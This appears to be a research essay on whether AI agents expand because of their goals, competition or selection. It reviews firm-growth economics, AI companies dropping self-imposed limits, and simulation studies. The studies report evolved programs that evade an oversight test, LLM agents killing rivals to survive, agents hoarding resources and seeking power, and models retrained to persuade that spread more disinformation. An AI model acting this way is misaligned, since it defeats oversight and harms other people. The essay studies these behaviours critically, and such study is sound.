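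Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed American firms born in 2004, in all sectors, for eight years to test the prediction of replicator dynamics that firms fitter than average gain market share. Profitability had almost no relation to growth and no significant effect on survival. Productivity (output per worker) was related to both, but growth depended more on whether productivity was improving than on how high it was. Productivity explained only a modest part of the differences in survival.

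In studies of established manufacturers in China, France, Germany, Britain and the United States, productivity accounts for roughly 15 to 20 percent of the variation in firms' growth, and profitability for about 5 percent. Most of the explained variation comes from lasting but unidentified differences between firms. Ambition could be one of them, but so could management quality or a good location.

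Studies may miss some of the selection because of how they measure productivity. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, point out that most use revenue, which mixes efficiency with price. Suppose one bakery makes 120 loaves per worker and sells them for $1 each, while another makes 100 and sells them for $1.20. Both bring in $120 per worker, but the first is more efficient and the second has customers who will pay more. Foster and colleagues studied industries with simple products, such as bread and ready-mixed concrete, where they could observe quantities and prices separately. Plants were less likely to close if they were more efficient or had stronger demand, and demand mattered more. Earlier studies had understated both effects because efficient producers tend to charge less.

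Markets therefore select at least against plants that are inefficient or lack customers. But a plant can be efficient and popular without growing, and the evidence that markets remove firms merely for staying small is much weaker.

### What shelters firms that stay small

One reason firms can survive without growing is that in some industries getting bigger brings little advantage. A plumber with ten vans can't fix a sink much more cheaply than a plumber with one. Hurst and Pugsley find that two thirds of small businesses are in 40 of 294 industries, mostly in fields such as plumbing, dentistry, law, hairdressing and restaurants. Among construction firms between 10 and 25 years old, those with fewer than 20 employees provided 38 percent of the jobs. In manufacturing, where large plants often have lower costs, the figure was 16 percent.

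Owners who enjoy their work can also survive on less money. Suppose a café owner could earn $60,000 working for someone else but values independence at $15,000 a year. The owner would be better off closing only if a competitor pushed their income below $45,000. *Wealth, Tastes, and Entrepreneurial Choice* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2016) includes this kind of benefit in a model of who starts businesses. In the model, people who want the benefit choose industries where firms are small. Staying small harms them least there, so their survival doesn't show that they could survive in every industry.

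The pressure to grow also depends on who owns the firm. A café owner who doesn't want to expand can refuse to sell to someone who does, but managers of a public company who refuse profitable growth may lose their jobs. A firm with unusually good products can also give up some profit for other aims and still pay investors what they require.

These shelters can disappear. A small grocer is safe until a large chain finds a way to sell the same food for less, and the grocer's modest goals don't affect whether that happens. A firm near the front of AI development has few such shelters to begin with. It needs enormous amounts of computing power to train the most capable models, so it usually has to raise money from outsiders, and a competitor's larger model can make its product from last year hard to sell.

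### AI companies that limited themselves

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its 2018 charter promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing and help that project. In 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. The company's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit.

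OpenAI's cap on investor returns did not limit the company's growth. Once every investor had reached the cap, further profits would still have benefited the nonprofit, whose mission had no obvious end. The cap would have mattered most if OpenAI had become extraordinarily profitable, because investors would then have had no financial reason to push for more.

In December 2024 OpenAI wrote that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors at that scale wanted conventional shares. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave employees another reason to restructure, writing that the cap on investors' returns had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in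 a world with many strong AGI companies. In October 2025 OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with conventional shares and no cap. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the corporation's board and received a stake of about 26 percent.

Critics thought OpenAI was abandoning its purpose by planning to end its nonprofit's control of the company. In April 2025 a group that included former employees and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. They argued that the nonprofit existed to make sure AGI benefits humanity, and that becoming more attractive to investors did not justify weakening the protections for that mission. The following month OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, but it still removed the cap on investors' returns.

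Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, committed in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it replaced this policy with one that had no unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It promised regular public reports on risk, and said it would delay development if it was leading the field and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

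Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead, and denied that the company was giving in to commercial pressure. Chris Painter of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, told the magazine the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

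Both companies relaxed their limits and pointed to competitors, which fits defensive expansion. But leaders who had come to want more growth would have reason to give the same explanation, since it is more sympathetic than ambition. Their statements therefore can't show whether the expansion was defensive.

The effect of investors is hard to separate from the effect of competitors because competition increases the amount of money a company needs. If OpenAI had been the only serious developer, it could have trained its models more slowly, raised less outside money each year and negotiated the cap from a stronger position. SoftBank's terms show that investors applied pressure, but not how much of that pressure would have existed without competitors, since a lone developer with an ambitious enough goal might have needed as much money.

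A company's aims can also change as people join and leave. Employees who object to faster growth may leave, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and new investors and staff may join because they expect growth. This would be selection within a company, though from outside it looks much like the same people changing their minds.

Only a comparison of many AI developers could show selection among companies. The survival of two companies that removed limits does not show that they would have failed if they had kept them.

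If competition makes a cap or a pause impractical, as the companies say, then a company with a secure lead, or one whose competitors had to accept the same limits by law, should be willing to restore it. If it refused, that would suggest the reason was investors or changed aims. It would be hard to agree on when these conditions had been met, though, because a company can nearly always point to a competitor that might catch up.

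## What happens when AI agents compete in experiments

Researchers can run a simulated market many times and change one thing each time, whereas they can't rerun the history of OpenAI without its competitors. What they can learn depends on the agents' abilities. If the agents can't want or foresee anything, any change in the population must come from selection or chance. If they can plan but nobody copies or replaces them, their behavior must come from their goals, their fears or habits from training.

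### Programs that only copy themselves

The ecologist Thomas Ray described the simulation Tierra in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He started it with one 80-instruction program that did nothing except copy itself into free memory. Random errors altered some of the copies. The programs shared one block of memory and took turns on the processor. When the memory was nearly full, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, usually the oldest first.

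Shorter programs took less time to copy, so they spread. Eventually a program of 45 instructions appeared that had lost the instructions for copying but could still reproduce, because Tierra let programs run their neighbors' code. This parasite needed a little over half as much copying per offspring as its host, but it declined whenever hosts became scarce. Some hosts evolved resistance. Others, which Ray called hyperparasites, took over the processor time of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves.

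No program in Tierra wanted processor time, so wanting it can't explain the parasites. But selection didn't start the programs' expansion either, because Ray had written the ancestor to copy itself, and it would have filled an empty memory without any rivals. Competition did change how the programs spread.

Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began developing in 1993, normally keeps each program in its own memory, where neighbors can't use its code. The programs compete for space, and researchers can give extra processor time to those that perform chosen calculations. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded nine logical operations, with the largest reward for the hardest. The hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It never evolved in 50 other populations where it was the only operation rewarded,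 so even a large reward can fail to produce a trait if the steps leading to it aren't rewarded.

In another Avida experiment, programs evolved to evade a test. As Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Ofria wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, because some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received his test inputs. When he made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, programs evolved to use their faster method only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect imperfect control of AI to select for evasion in this way, and here it happened in programs far too simple to understand that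 anyone was testing them.

### Selection among language-model agents

Language models can plan, which makes selection harder to isolate. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, avoided this problem by telling their agents nothing about the competition. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers, in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a task.

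Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other charged them 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Claude created replacements for bankrupt agents by rewriting the prompts of agents chosen at random from the five most profitable. In a control version without money, two random agents disappeared each round and random survivors supplied the new prompts. No agent ever learned the payment rule or its own results. The researchers ran each version ten times.

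| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Charging agents for tokens halved the amount they wrote. Their accuracy also collapsed, because the model is bad at long multiplication when it doesn't write out the steps. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator." The market didn't reward wrong answers, but they spread because agents that skipped the steps were charged for fewer tokens. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder, which happened in none of the control runs.

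Selection worked here without making the agents successful, because the survivors only had to do better than the others. An agent that writes 309 tokens a round loses 209 units each time and goes bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that writes 160 loses 60 and lasts until the seventeenth.

Accuracy also rose in the random-replacement control, from 38 to 67 percent. That rise could be chance, but Claude may also tend to add advice about careful work whenever it rewrites a prompt. Without the control, the whole rise to 94 percent would have seemed to come from selection. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) lacked such a control. Agents in that experiment played a game about giving to each other, and the most successful half survived each of ten generations. Giving increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those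 built on GPT-4o, but either trend might have come from how the models passed on their strategies rather than from selection.

Large changes required few replacements. The market that fined mistakes replaced fewer than 20 agents per run, an average of less than one per place. No agent in these markets could take anything from another, and an agent's income didn't depend on what the others did, so the experiment separates the effects of selection from those of fear very well. But it doesn't directly test expansion, because the number of agents was fixed and agents couldn't buy anything with their money. If prompts that led agents to hoard processors also made them profitable, the same process would presumably spread those prompts.

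*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) calculates which types of agent would spread instead of running successive generations. Three types of Kimi-K2 agent, each with a different objective, play games in which players submit programs and can read each other's code. The researchers then put the payoffs into the replicator equation. This makes it easy to test many mixtures of types, but it assumes that every copy is faithful, and the drift in the random-replacement control suggests that copies made by a language model may not be.

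### Agents that never change

In a second group of experiments, researchers keep the agents' model and instructions the same and change their circumstances. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed eight models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents gather food. Their agents used up energy at every step and died when it ran out, but nobody told them to survive. They could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

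In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Killing the other would roughly double an agent's remaining life. Five of the eight models never attacked. In another test, the researchers told the agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned that the poison would kill them.

| Model | Attacked when starving | Attacked after reading that it was a player in a game | Obeyed the order to cross the poison |
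|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct learned from human writing, but a single drive doesn't explain the results for individual models very well. Gemini-2.5-Pro killed to live a little longer in half the trials, yet entered lethal poison every time somebody asked it to. Claude-3.5-Haiku usually refused to enter the poison but gave away its energy in 83 percent of the starvation trials.

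The samples are also small. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model in each condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the standard wording and in one of six with the extra sentence about a game. If the extra sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

If the effect of that sentence is real, it has more than one possible explanation. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked out of something like a genuine survival instinct, which the game wording removed. It could also have been continuing a familiar kind of story. The standard instructions told agents that they could "attack and kill other agents", and the form they filled in at every step had a line for naming a victim. Language models are trained on many stories in which starving strangers have the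 chance to kill each other. The researchers tried milder phrases, such as "attack" without "kill", and saw similar behavior, but those phrases still suggest violence.

The same project also tested agents without rivals. Alone on the grid, GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. This appears to be expansion without competition, but it isn't a clean test. The agent had no stated goal that the energy could serve, and the standard instructions described other agents that could attack, so it might have been preparing for rivals.

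Models also behaved differently in larger groups. When the researchers capped the population at 60, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. The agents that stopped had neighbors that could kill them, so the presence of rivals alone evidently doesn't make every agent keep expanding, at least when food is plentiful and few neighbors attack.

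### Swapping values in a simulated town

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to swapping the agents' goals. The researchers put 25 GPT-4o agents in a town with three factories for 50 or 100 simulated days. Each agent started with about eight units of cash and needed roughly one a day to stay alive. The agents could work, give cash away, attack each other, propose factory mergers, or pay to bring in a new resident. In each condition, the researchers told the agents to embrace or reject one of ten human values, such as power or benevolence. They ran each condition three times.

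The agents' values made a large difference. Towns whose agents rejected benevolence soon lost most of their population. Betrayal rose with the instruction to value power (a correlation of 0.87) and fell with the instruction to reject it (−0.87). If competition had forced all agents to behave the same way, changing their values should have mattered much less. But selection had little chance to affect the results, because deaths can't change the mix of values when every agent has the same one, and 100 days may be too short for one type to displace another in a mixed town.

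The instructions also strongly encouraged the agents to play a part. The one about power was to pursue "authority, dominance, and influence", and a general rule, partly in capital letters, forbade acting out of character. The experiment shows that GPT-4o agents can act on assigned values under competition, but it is much weaker evidence about which values they would act on without such instructions.

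Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate ambition from need. They had GPT-5 label actions in each run's logs as power-seeking if they aimed at more control or resources than an agent needed for short-term survival, and as self-preservation if they aimed to avoid something like starvation. The researchers checked 30 excerpts by hand and found no mistakes. But the distinction leaves out defensive expansion. In this town, an attacker's chance of success depends on how much more cash it has than its victim. The chance is 50 percent with equal amounts and about 88 percent if the attacker has two units more, and a failed attack has no effect. An agent that already has enough to eat is therefore safer if it keeps saving, but a judge following these definitions could easily count the extra savings as power-seeking.

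Factory mergers raise a similar problem. When 25 workers divide evenly among the three factories, each factory runs at about two thirds of its capacity, so the town produces about 17 units a day for 25 residents who need one each. If all 25 worked in one merged factory, it would produce almost 25 units. GPT-5's instructions listed pushing for mergers to control wages as an example of power-seeking, but a merger might also be the only way to feed everyone.

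### Changing the pressure

If scarcity makes agents fight, they should fight more as survival becomes harder. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, tested this with 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents on a small grid by varying how much food each agent needed per turn. The title refers to a psychological law that performance peaks at moderate stress. Only six of the project's 22 runs, shown in the first six rows below, varied the food requirement while keeping the food supply constant.

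| Food needed per turn | Attacks | Trades | Survivors | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 | 11 | 3 | 60 |
| 2 (repeat) | 85 | 12 | 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 63 | 12 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 61 | 29 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 39 | 16 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 19 | 8 | 1 | 20 |
| 2, with competition for mates | 0 | 6 | 12 of 19 | 40 |

The agents attacked fewer times as food requirements rose, mainly because they died sooner. Attacks made up 19 of 201 actions in the hardest run, or about 9 percent, which was similar to their share in the milder runs. Greater hardship therefore did not make these agents noticeably more aggressive. Trade peaked at a food requirement of 5, but that peak comes from a single run.

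The mildest setting also had more deaths than the food supply made necessary. The grid produced up to 24 units of food a turn, enough for 12 agents that each need 2, but only three or four survived. The agents either gathered badly or killed each other even though there was enough food for most of them.

In the version shown in the last row, eight agents could propose reproduction, eight others could accept or refuse, and no agent attacked. Pasichnyk suggests that competing for mates is a softer kind of pressure that removes aggression. That may be right, but this was a single run with a smaller grid, fewer turns, and new options to send messages and reproduce. Food needs were the same as in the two runs with 76 and 85 attacks, and seven of the 19 agents died, so survival was still at stake. Rerunning this version with reproduction switched off would show whether competing for mates prevented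 attacks.

### When success changes the agents

Companies that use AI in a market often retrain it on whatever worked. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied the effect of this on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 customers, and El and Zou trained the model on the winner. They did the same with election statements and social media posts. Each task used 1,024 products, candidates or news stories for training and another 1,024 for testing. A second training method also taught the model to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

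The trained models usually beat their untrained versions, with win rates up to 7.5 percentage points above an even split. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. GPT-4o then checked the test outputs for harmful content. The last column gives the results of the two training methods.

| Harmful content | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
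| False claims about products | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4%, 1.3% |
| False claims about products | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4%, 2.6% |
| Populist election statements | Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0%, 29.9% |
| Populist election statements | Llama | 23.0% | 24.5%, 25.0% |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0%, 4.8% |
| Disinformation in posts | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6%, 5.5% |

The largest increase El and Zou report, 188.6 percent, is a rise from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. They also used a second audience, which they described by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. With that audience, populism and false product claims still rose by almost a fifth on average, but disinformation in election statements did not rise.

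The experiment shows that training a model to persuade can make it less honest, but it doesn't show that this requires rivals. Each pitch competed only with another draft by the same model. A monopolist that wanted to persuade more customers could train its model the same way. Qwen also made more false claims even though training barely improved its sales, so some of the increase may come simply from retraining the model. Training another copy on randomly chosen drafts would show how much.

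Whether this counts as selection depends on how the population is defined. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies training within a single model as development, and reserves "selection" for people copying, modifying or abandoning whole models. On this view, El and Zou changed the behavior of two individual models. Selection would begin when companies using the more persuasive version won customers and other companies copied it.

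*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model that selects agents both for completing tasks and for following a rule of conduct. Copies of an agent must either do the task or follow the rule, and only copies that take the rewarded action reproduce. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 percent. A copy that always does the task has the best chance of reproducing, but a lineage made up entirely of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80 percent of its copies do the task and 20 percent follow the rule. If each successful copy leaves two offspring, that lineage grows by about 21 percent per generation on average, compared with 5 percent for one that splits 95 to 5.

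Selection on success can preserve restraint, provided that the environment sometimes rewards restraint in every copy at once and that unsuccessful copies leave no offspring. An environment that rewarded only success at the task would eliminate restraint.

The accompanying experiments trained small neural networks, not language models, and copied none of them, so they test learning rather than selection. The networks first spent 20,000 rounds learning when people reward conduct, then 3,000 rounds in an environment that rewarded only the task. Among networks that learned to predict which action would earn a reward, those that kept retraining on their whole history broke rules about 12 percent of the time by the end. Those that trained only on the latest observation broke rules more than 97 percent of the time within about 500 rounds. Each result is an average over five runs.

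Memory also preserved bad habits. Networks with full memory that first went through 2,000 rounds of task-only training still broke rules about 10 percent of the time after 20,000 rounds of human feedback. Similarly, how long agents kept expanding after their rivals were gone might depend on how much of their past they kept learning from.

### A design that could separate the causes

None of these experiments varies goals, rivals and selection independently. Zhang and colleagues changed the agents' values but never removed their rivals. Pilgrim and colleagues changed how selection worked but gave the agents no threat to respond to. Masumori and Ikegami ran agents alone and in groups but did not keep the task and conditions the same. A better experiment would test combinations of all three factors.

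An experiment could give each agent a transcription job and a budget for renting servers. Half the agents would have a bounded goal, transcribing 100 recordings, and would receive reliable confirmation when they finished, so they would have no reason to spend resources checking. The others would have an open-ended goal, transcribing as many recordings as possible. Researchers would measure how many servers each agent acquires beyond what its job requires.

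In half the simulated worlds, other agents could take over poorly guarded servers. In the other half, the agent would be alone and know it. Its servers would break down as often as rivals captured servers in the first half, and the same guards would protect against both. Without matching these losses, an agent that bought spares only because it sometimes lost servers would seem to be reacting to rivals. The researchers would also replace the same number of agents per round in every world, copying the agents with the most servers in half the worlds and random agents in the rest. An agent that was alone in its world could still belong to a population in which the researchers copied the agents with the most servers.

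For agents with the bounded goal, the explanations then make different predictions.

| Rivals | Which agents the researchers copy | Extra servers if fear of rivals matters | Extra servers if selection matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random ones | No more than breakdowns justify | No trend |
| None | The richest | No more than breakdowns justify | Rise over the generations |
| Present | Random ones | More from the first round | No trend |
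| Present | The richest | More from the first round | Rise over the generations |

Agents with the open-ended goal should acquire extra servers even in the first row. Comparing them with the bounded agents in every row would show how much the goal matters once rivals and selection are present. Copying an agent would have to leave the sentence stating its goal unchanged, since a rewritten prompt might change the goal from 100 recordings to as many as possible. After the last round, the researchers could move the surviving agents into empty worlds to see whether they kept expanding, then give them new goals.

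The instructions should use neutral language to describe servers changing hands, avoiding words like "kill", and should not tell the agents to stay in character. The researchers could also repeat the experiment with several prompt wordings and models, including recent models, since most of the agents in these studies ran on models now well behind the best. Two goals, two kinds of world and two ways of copying make eight combinations. Ten runs of each would take 80 runs per model, which is feasible, since Zhang and colleagues completed 312.

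The hardest result to explain would be bounded agents that kept buying servers even when they were alone, safe from breakdowns and copied only at random. Neither rivals nor selection in the experiment could explain the purchases, and the assigned goal wouldn't call for them. The agents would have to be acting on something they learned in training, such as an unstated goal or a habit of playing characters who always want more.

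## Whether bounded agents can compete without changing their goals

An agent that wants to transcribe only 100 recordings can rent servers just as fast as a rival that wants to transcribe as many as possible. If bounded agents can compete this way, competition might change their behavior without changing their goals.

### Copying the competition

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a general version of this idea. The assumption is that whatever an AI with unwanted goals could do to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. The name comes from an argument about games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game can't have a winning strategy, because the first player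 could make any opening move and then use that strategy too.

Suppose such an AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the rest. People could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could do whatever the AI does. By symmetry, every group should expect to end up with as much as the AI, so people should expect to keep 99 percent. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

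Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption seems plausible because most influence comes from resources, and resources serve almost any goal. If one AI finds a profitable way to trade, another can trade the same way and use the profits for its own goals. Some strategies are harder to copy. For example, an agent can favor partners who share its values, but a rival gains less from doing the same if fewer partners share the rival's values. A majority can therefore copy a minority more easily than the reverse, which puts bounded agents at a disadvantage if they are rare. Christiano treats the assumption as a reasonable default rather than as strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail.

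A bounded goal makes copying easier in one respect, because pursuing it uses few resources. Suppose a sand counter and its rival each start with 100 units that grow by 5 percent a year. The rival reinvests everything, while the sand counter uses 1 unit a year for counting and reinvests the rest. The sand counter falls behind, but it will always have at least 80 percent as much as its rival, because 1 unit a year becomes a smaller and smaller part of its growth. An agent that always used a fifth of its growth would also use 1 unit in the first year, but it would have only half as much as its rival after 72 years and would keep falling further behind.

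The sand counter's behavior, however, is no longer bounded. After a century it owns about 10,500 units, all to protect a task that needs one unit a year. Its expansion is defensive, but an observer who saw only its holdings couldn't distinguish it from an agent that wants everything. Its neighbors would have the same reason to arm against it as against such an agent. The difference would become visible only if the competition ended.

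A bounded agent may not have to start growing immediately. In the replicator dynamics example, the growing type had only 10 units after 47 periods, while the others had 99. If the others had then begun to grow equally fast, it would have stayed at about a tenth of their size. A bounded agent could therefore stay small for a long time and keep growth in reserve, as long as it can notice rivals' growth in time to respond and resources are still available. This plan fails when resources go permanently to whoever arrives first.

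### Racing for unclaimed territory

Writers on this subject often use outer space as an example of such a race. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models colonists who travel between "oases" such as stars. Each colony grows for a while and then launches seeds, probes that can start new colonies. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so the first seed to land owns it.

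Suppose a patient colony waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds. If one seed in 100 survives the journey, the colony leaves ten daughter colonies. An impatient colony that launches as soon as it has 100 seeds leaves only one daughter, but that daughter is farther ahead. At the front of the wave, selection favors launching earlier and earlier until each colony leaves an average of one surviving daughter, because any colony that could leave more could give up the extra daughters to launch sooner.

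Hanson concludes that colonists at the front would come to value mainly what keeps them there. Colonists who fell behind but kept those values would hurry to catch up instead of building anything lasting. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists might start with many kinds of goals, including bounded ones, but only some of those goals would persist at the front.

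The model assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate, that colonies act independently, and that the wave travels long enough for selection to dominate. Hanson lists coordination between colonies as one of the model's omissions.

The researcher Carl Shulman argues that patient altruists would lose very little in a race to colonize space. He imagines one civilization that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and another that only wants to spread as fast as possible. The altruists can spread almost as fast if they wait to create happy lives until they have reached the farthest galaxies they can. Their probes need only an extra instruction about what to do at the end, which Shulman estimates might slow them by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years they would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four days, and chance events such as meteorite impacts would matter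 far more.

That tiny handicap would eventually decide the race if space were unlimited, but the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has to end. Shulman also expects little drift in the probes' goals, since computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors. As the last galaxies fill up, burning resources for extra speed brings smaller and smaller returns, so the altruists could stop burning them well before they ran out.

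Hanson accepted that this could work for patient agents that controlled a large part of the original frontier, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

The outcome depends partly on how many generations the race lasts. Sandberg (2018) points out in *Space races* that Hanson's colonists make short trips, so selection acts over many generations. Probes that flew directly to distant galaxies would need only a few. Sandberg also calculates that high speed takes few resources compared with what it can win. With perfect conversion of matter into energy, one solar system could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes toward every star in the reachable universe at about 96 percent of the speed of light. The main exception is a race in which both sides have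 reached the highest speed their probes can survive. Each extra probe then adds another chance of winning, and the racers could put any amount of resources into them.

Shulman's altruists have an open-ended goal, since they always want more happy lives. An agent that wants to count the sand on one beach has no use for distant galaxies, so it has a reason to race for them only if the winner might later return and take the beach.

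### Values that are a handicap

In a 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for cases where copying a rival's strategy fails. His main example is locust-like values, which prize growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. Suppose agents with these values reach a galaxy and burn all of it to travel 1 percent faster to the next one. Altruists who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy lives can't do the same without destroying the resources those lives would need.

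How much the extra speed helps depends on where each group starts. If locusts and altruists set out from opposite ends of a row of galaxies, a 1 percent speed advantage lets the locusts reach 50.25 percent of the galaxies first. If they set out together from the same end, the locusts reach every galaxy first.

A sand counter could copy the locusts because it doesn't care what happens to any galaxy beyond its beach. In this respect, a narrow goal is less of a handicap than a generous one. But the sand counter would do as much damage as the locusts while it competed, so its bounded goal would do little to protect anyone else living in those galaxies.

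Carlsmith lists several other handicaps, which affect bounded agents to different degrees.

| Handicap | What a rival can do instead | Effect on a bounded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Moral constraints | Lie, steal or break promises | None, unless it has constraints as well as its goal |
| Something vulnerable to protect | Put its resources elsewhere, or threaten the vulnerable thing | Severe, if its goal depends on one particular thing |
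| Preventing value drift | Build successors without checking their goals | Severe, since an unchecked successor might not be bounded |
| Time spent on reflection | Act immediately | Small, if the goal is simple |

Christiano's list of failures also includes the vulnerability problem. An AI that wants to do whatever a certain person wants must keep that person alive and safe from manipulation. A rival that wants paperclips can threaten to release a plague, and the AI can't make an equivalent threat. Similarly, the sand counter can only do its work at its beach, while a pi calculator can move to another star and continue there.

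Threats can also help a small group against a large one. For example, 1 percent of agents could threaten to destroy the world unless they receive half of it. Christiano notes that the other 99 percent can't copy this strategy, because they already hold nearly everything and would lose it.

Delaying expansion to reflect may be a smaller handicap than it looks. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, a probe can make up for leaving a year late by traveling faster by a billionth of the speed of light, unless it is already at its maximum speed. In another of his examples, two groups from the same solar system race to a destination 200 light-years away. The larger group, with four fifths of the system's resources, leaves immediately and arrives after 240 years. The smaller group would lose if it also left immediately, but arrives after 214 years by gathering resources nearby first.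 It wins if it gathers for between about 7 and 40 years. Sandberg calls the larger group's haste a strategic mistake, since it could have gathered resources too.

Real competition might never produce locusts. Carlsmith concedes that it is a little like cheating to pick the value system that would do best against good values and then worry about losing to it. But he also describes a gradient toward locusts, in which agents that start to value growth for its own sake may gain an advantage, so selection would favor them.

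### Whether defense would be easier in space

Locusts that reach most galaxies first still have to take the rest by force. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated a chance of about 80 percent that defense has the advantage in space in most respects. On that estimate, doing nothing about locusts would lose only about 20 percent of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is wary of people's confidence about this, though he says he is no expert in the physics.

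Sandberg argues that a civilization that can turn matter into energy could deter invaders by burning its resources before they are captured. An invader would use a lot of its own resources on the attack and gain nothing, so it would do better not to attack. Sandberg adds that this fails if the invader wants something other than resources. Locusts could be an exception, because they might be content for the resources to burn.

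The threat may also be less believable from a bounded agent. If an invader offered to leave the beach alone, the sand counter would do better to hand over everything else than to burn it. The sand counter would lose nothing it values as long as the invader kept its word, while the same deal would be a disaster for an agent with an open-ended goal.

Nobody has any evidence about interstellar war, so figures like 80 percent are guesses. As Sandberg argues, the answer depends on whether an attacker could capture resources intact.

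### Races that everyone wants to stop

Some competition leaves every party worse off, and Carlsmith treats this as an easier problem. Two paperclip makers that use up half their metal racing each other to the next mine would both prefer to split the mine and keep the metal. The two bounded agents in the contest model would also both gain by signing an enforceable agreement to disarm.

Locusts would reject an agreement to stop expanding, because they want to burn resources. Carlsmith compares cooperating with them to cooperating with a leopard. One way to tell whether expansion comes from goals or from competition is therefore to ask whether each party would accept such an agreement if it could be enforced. If all of them would, the difficulty is enforcing it. If one wouldn't, the others have to contain that party, outcompete it or prevent anyone from creating it, and Carlsmith finds the amount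 of control this might require frightening.

Hanson's race can start as a problem of competition and become a problem of goals. At the start, colonists may all want to avoid burning the commons. If the race continues until selection has filled the front with colonists who value speed above everything else, nobody there will want to stop. Hanson (2008) writes that the mix of types among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era".

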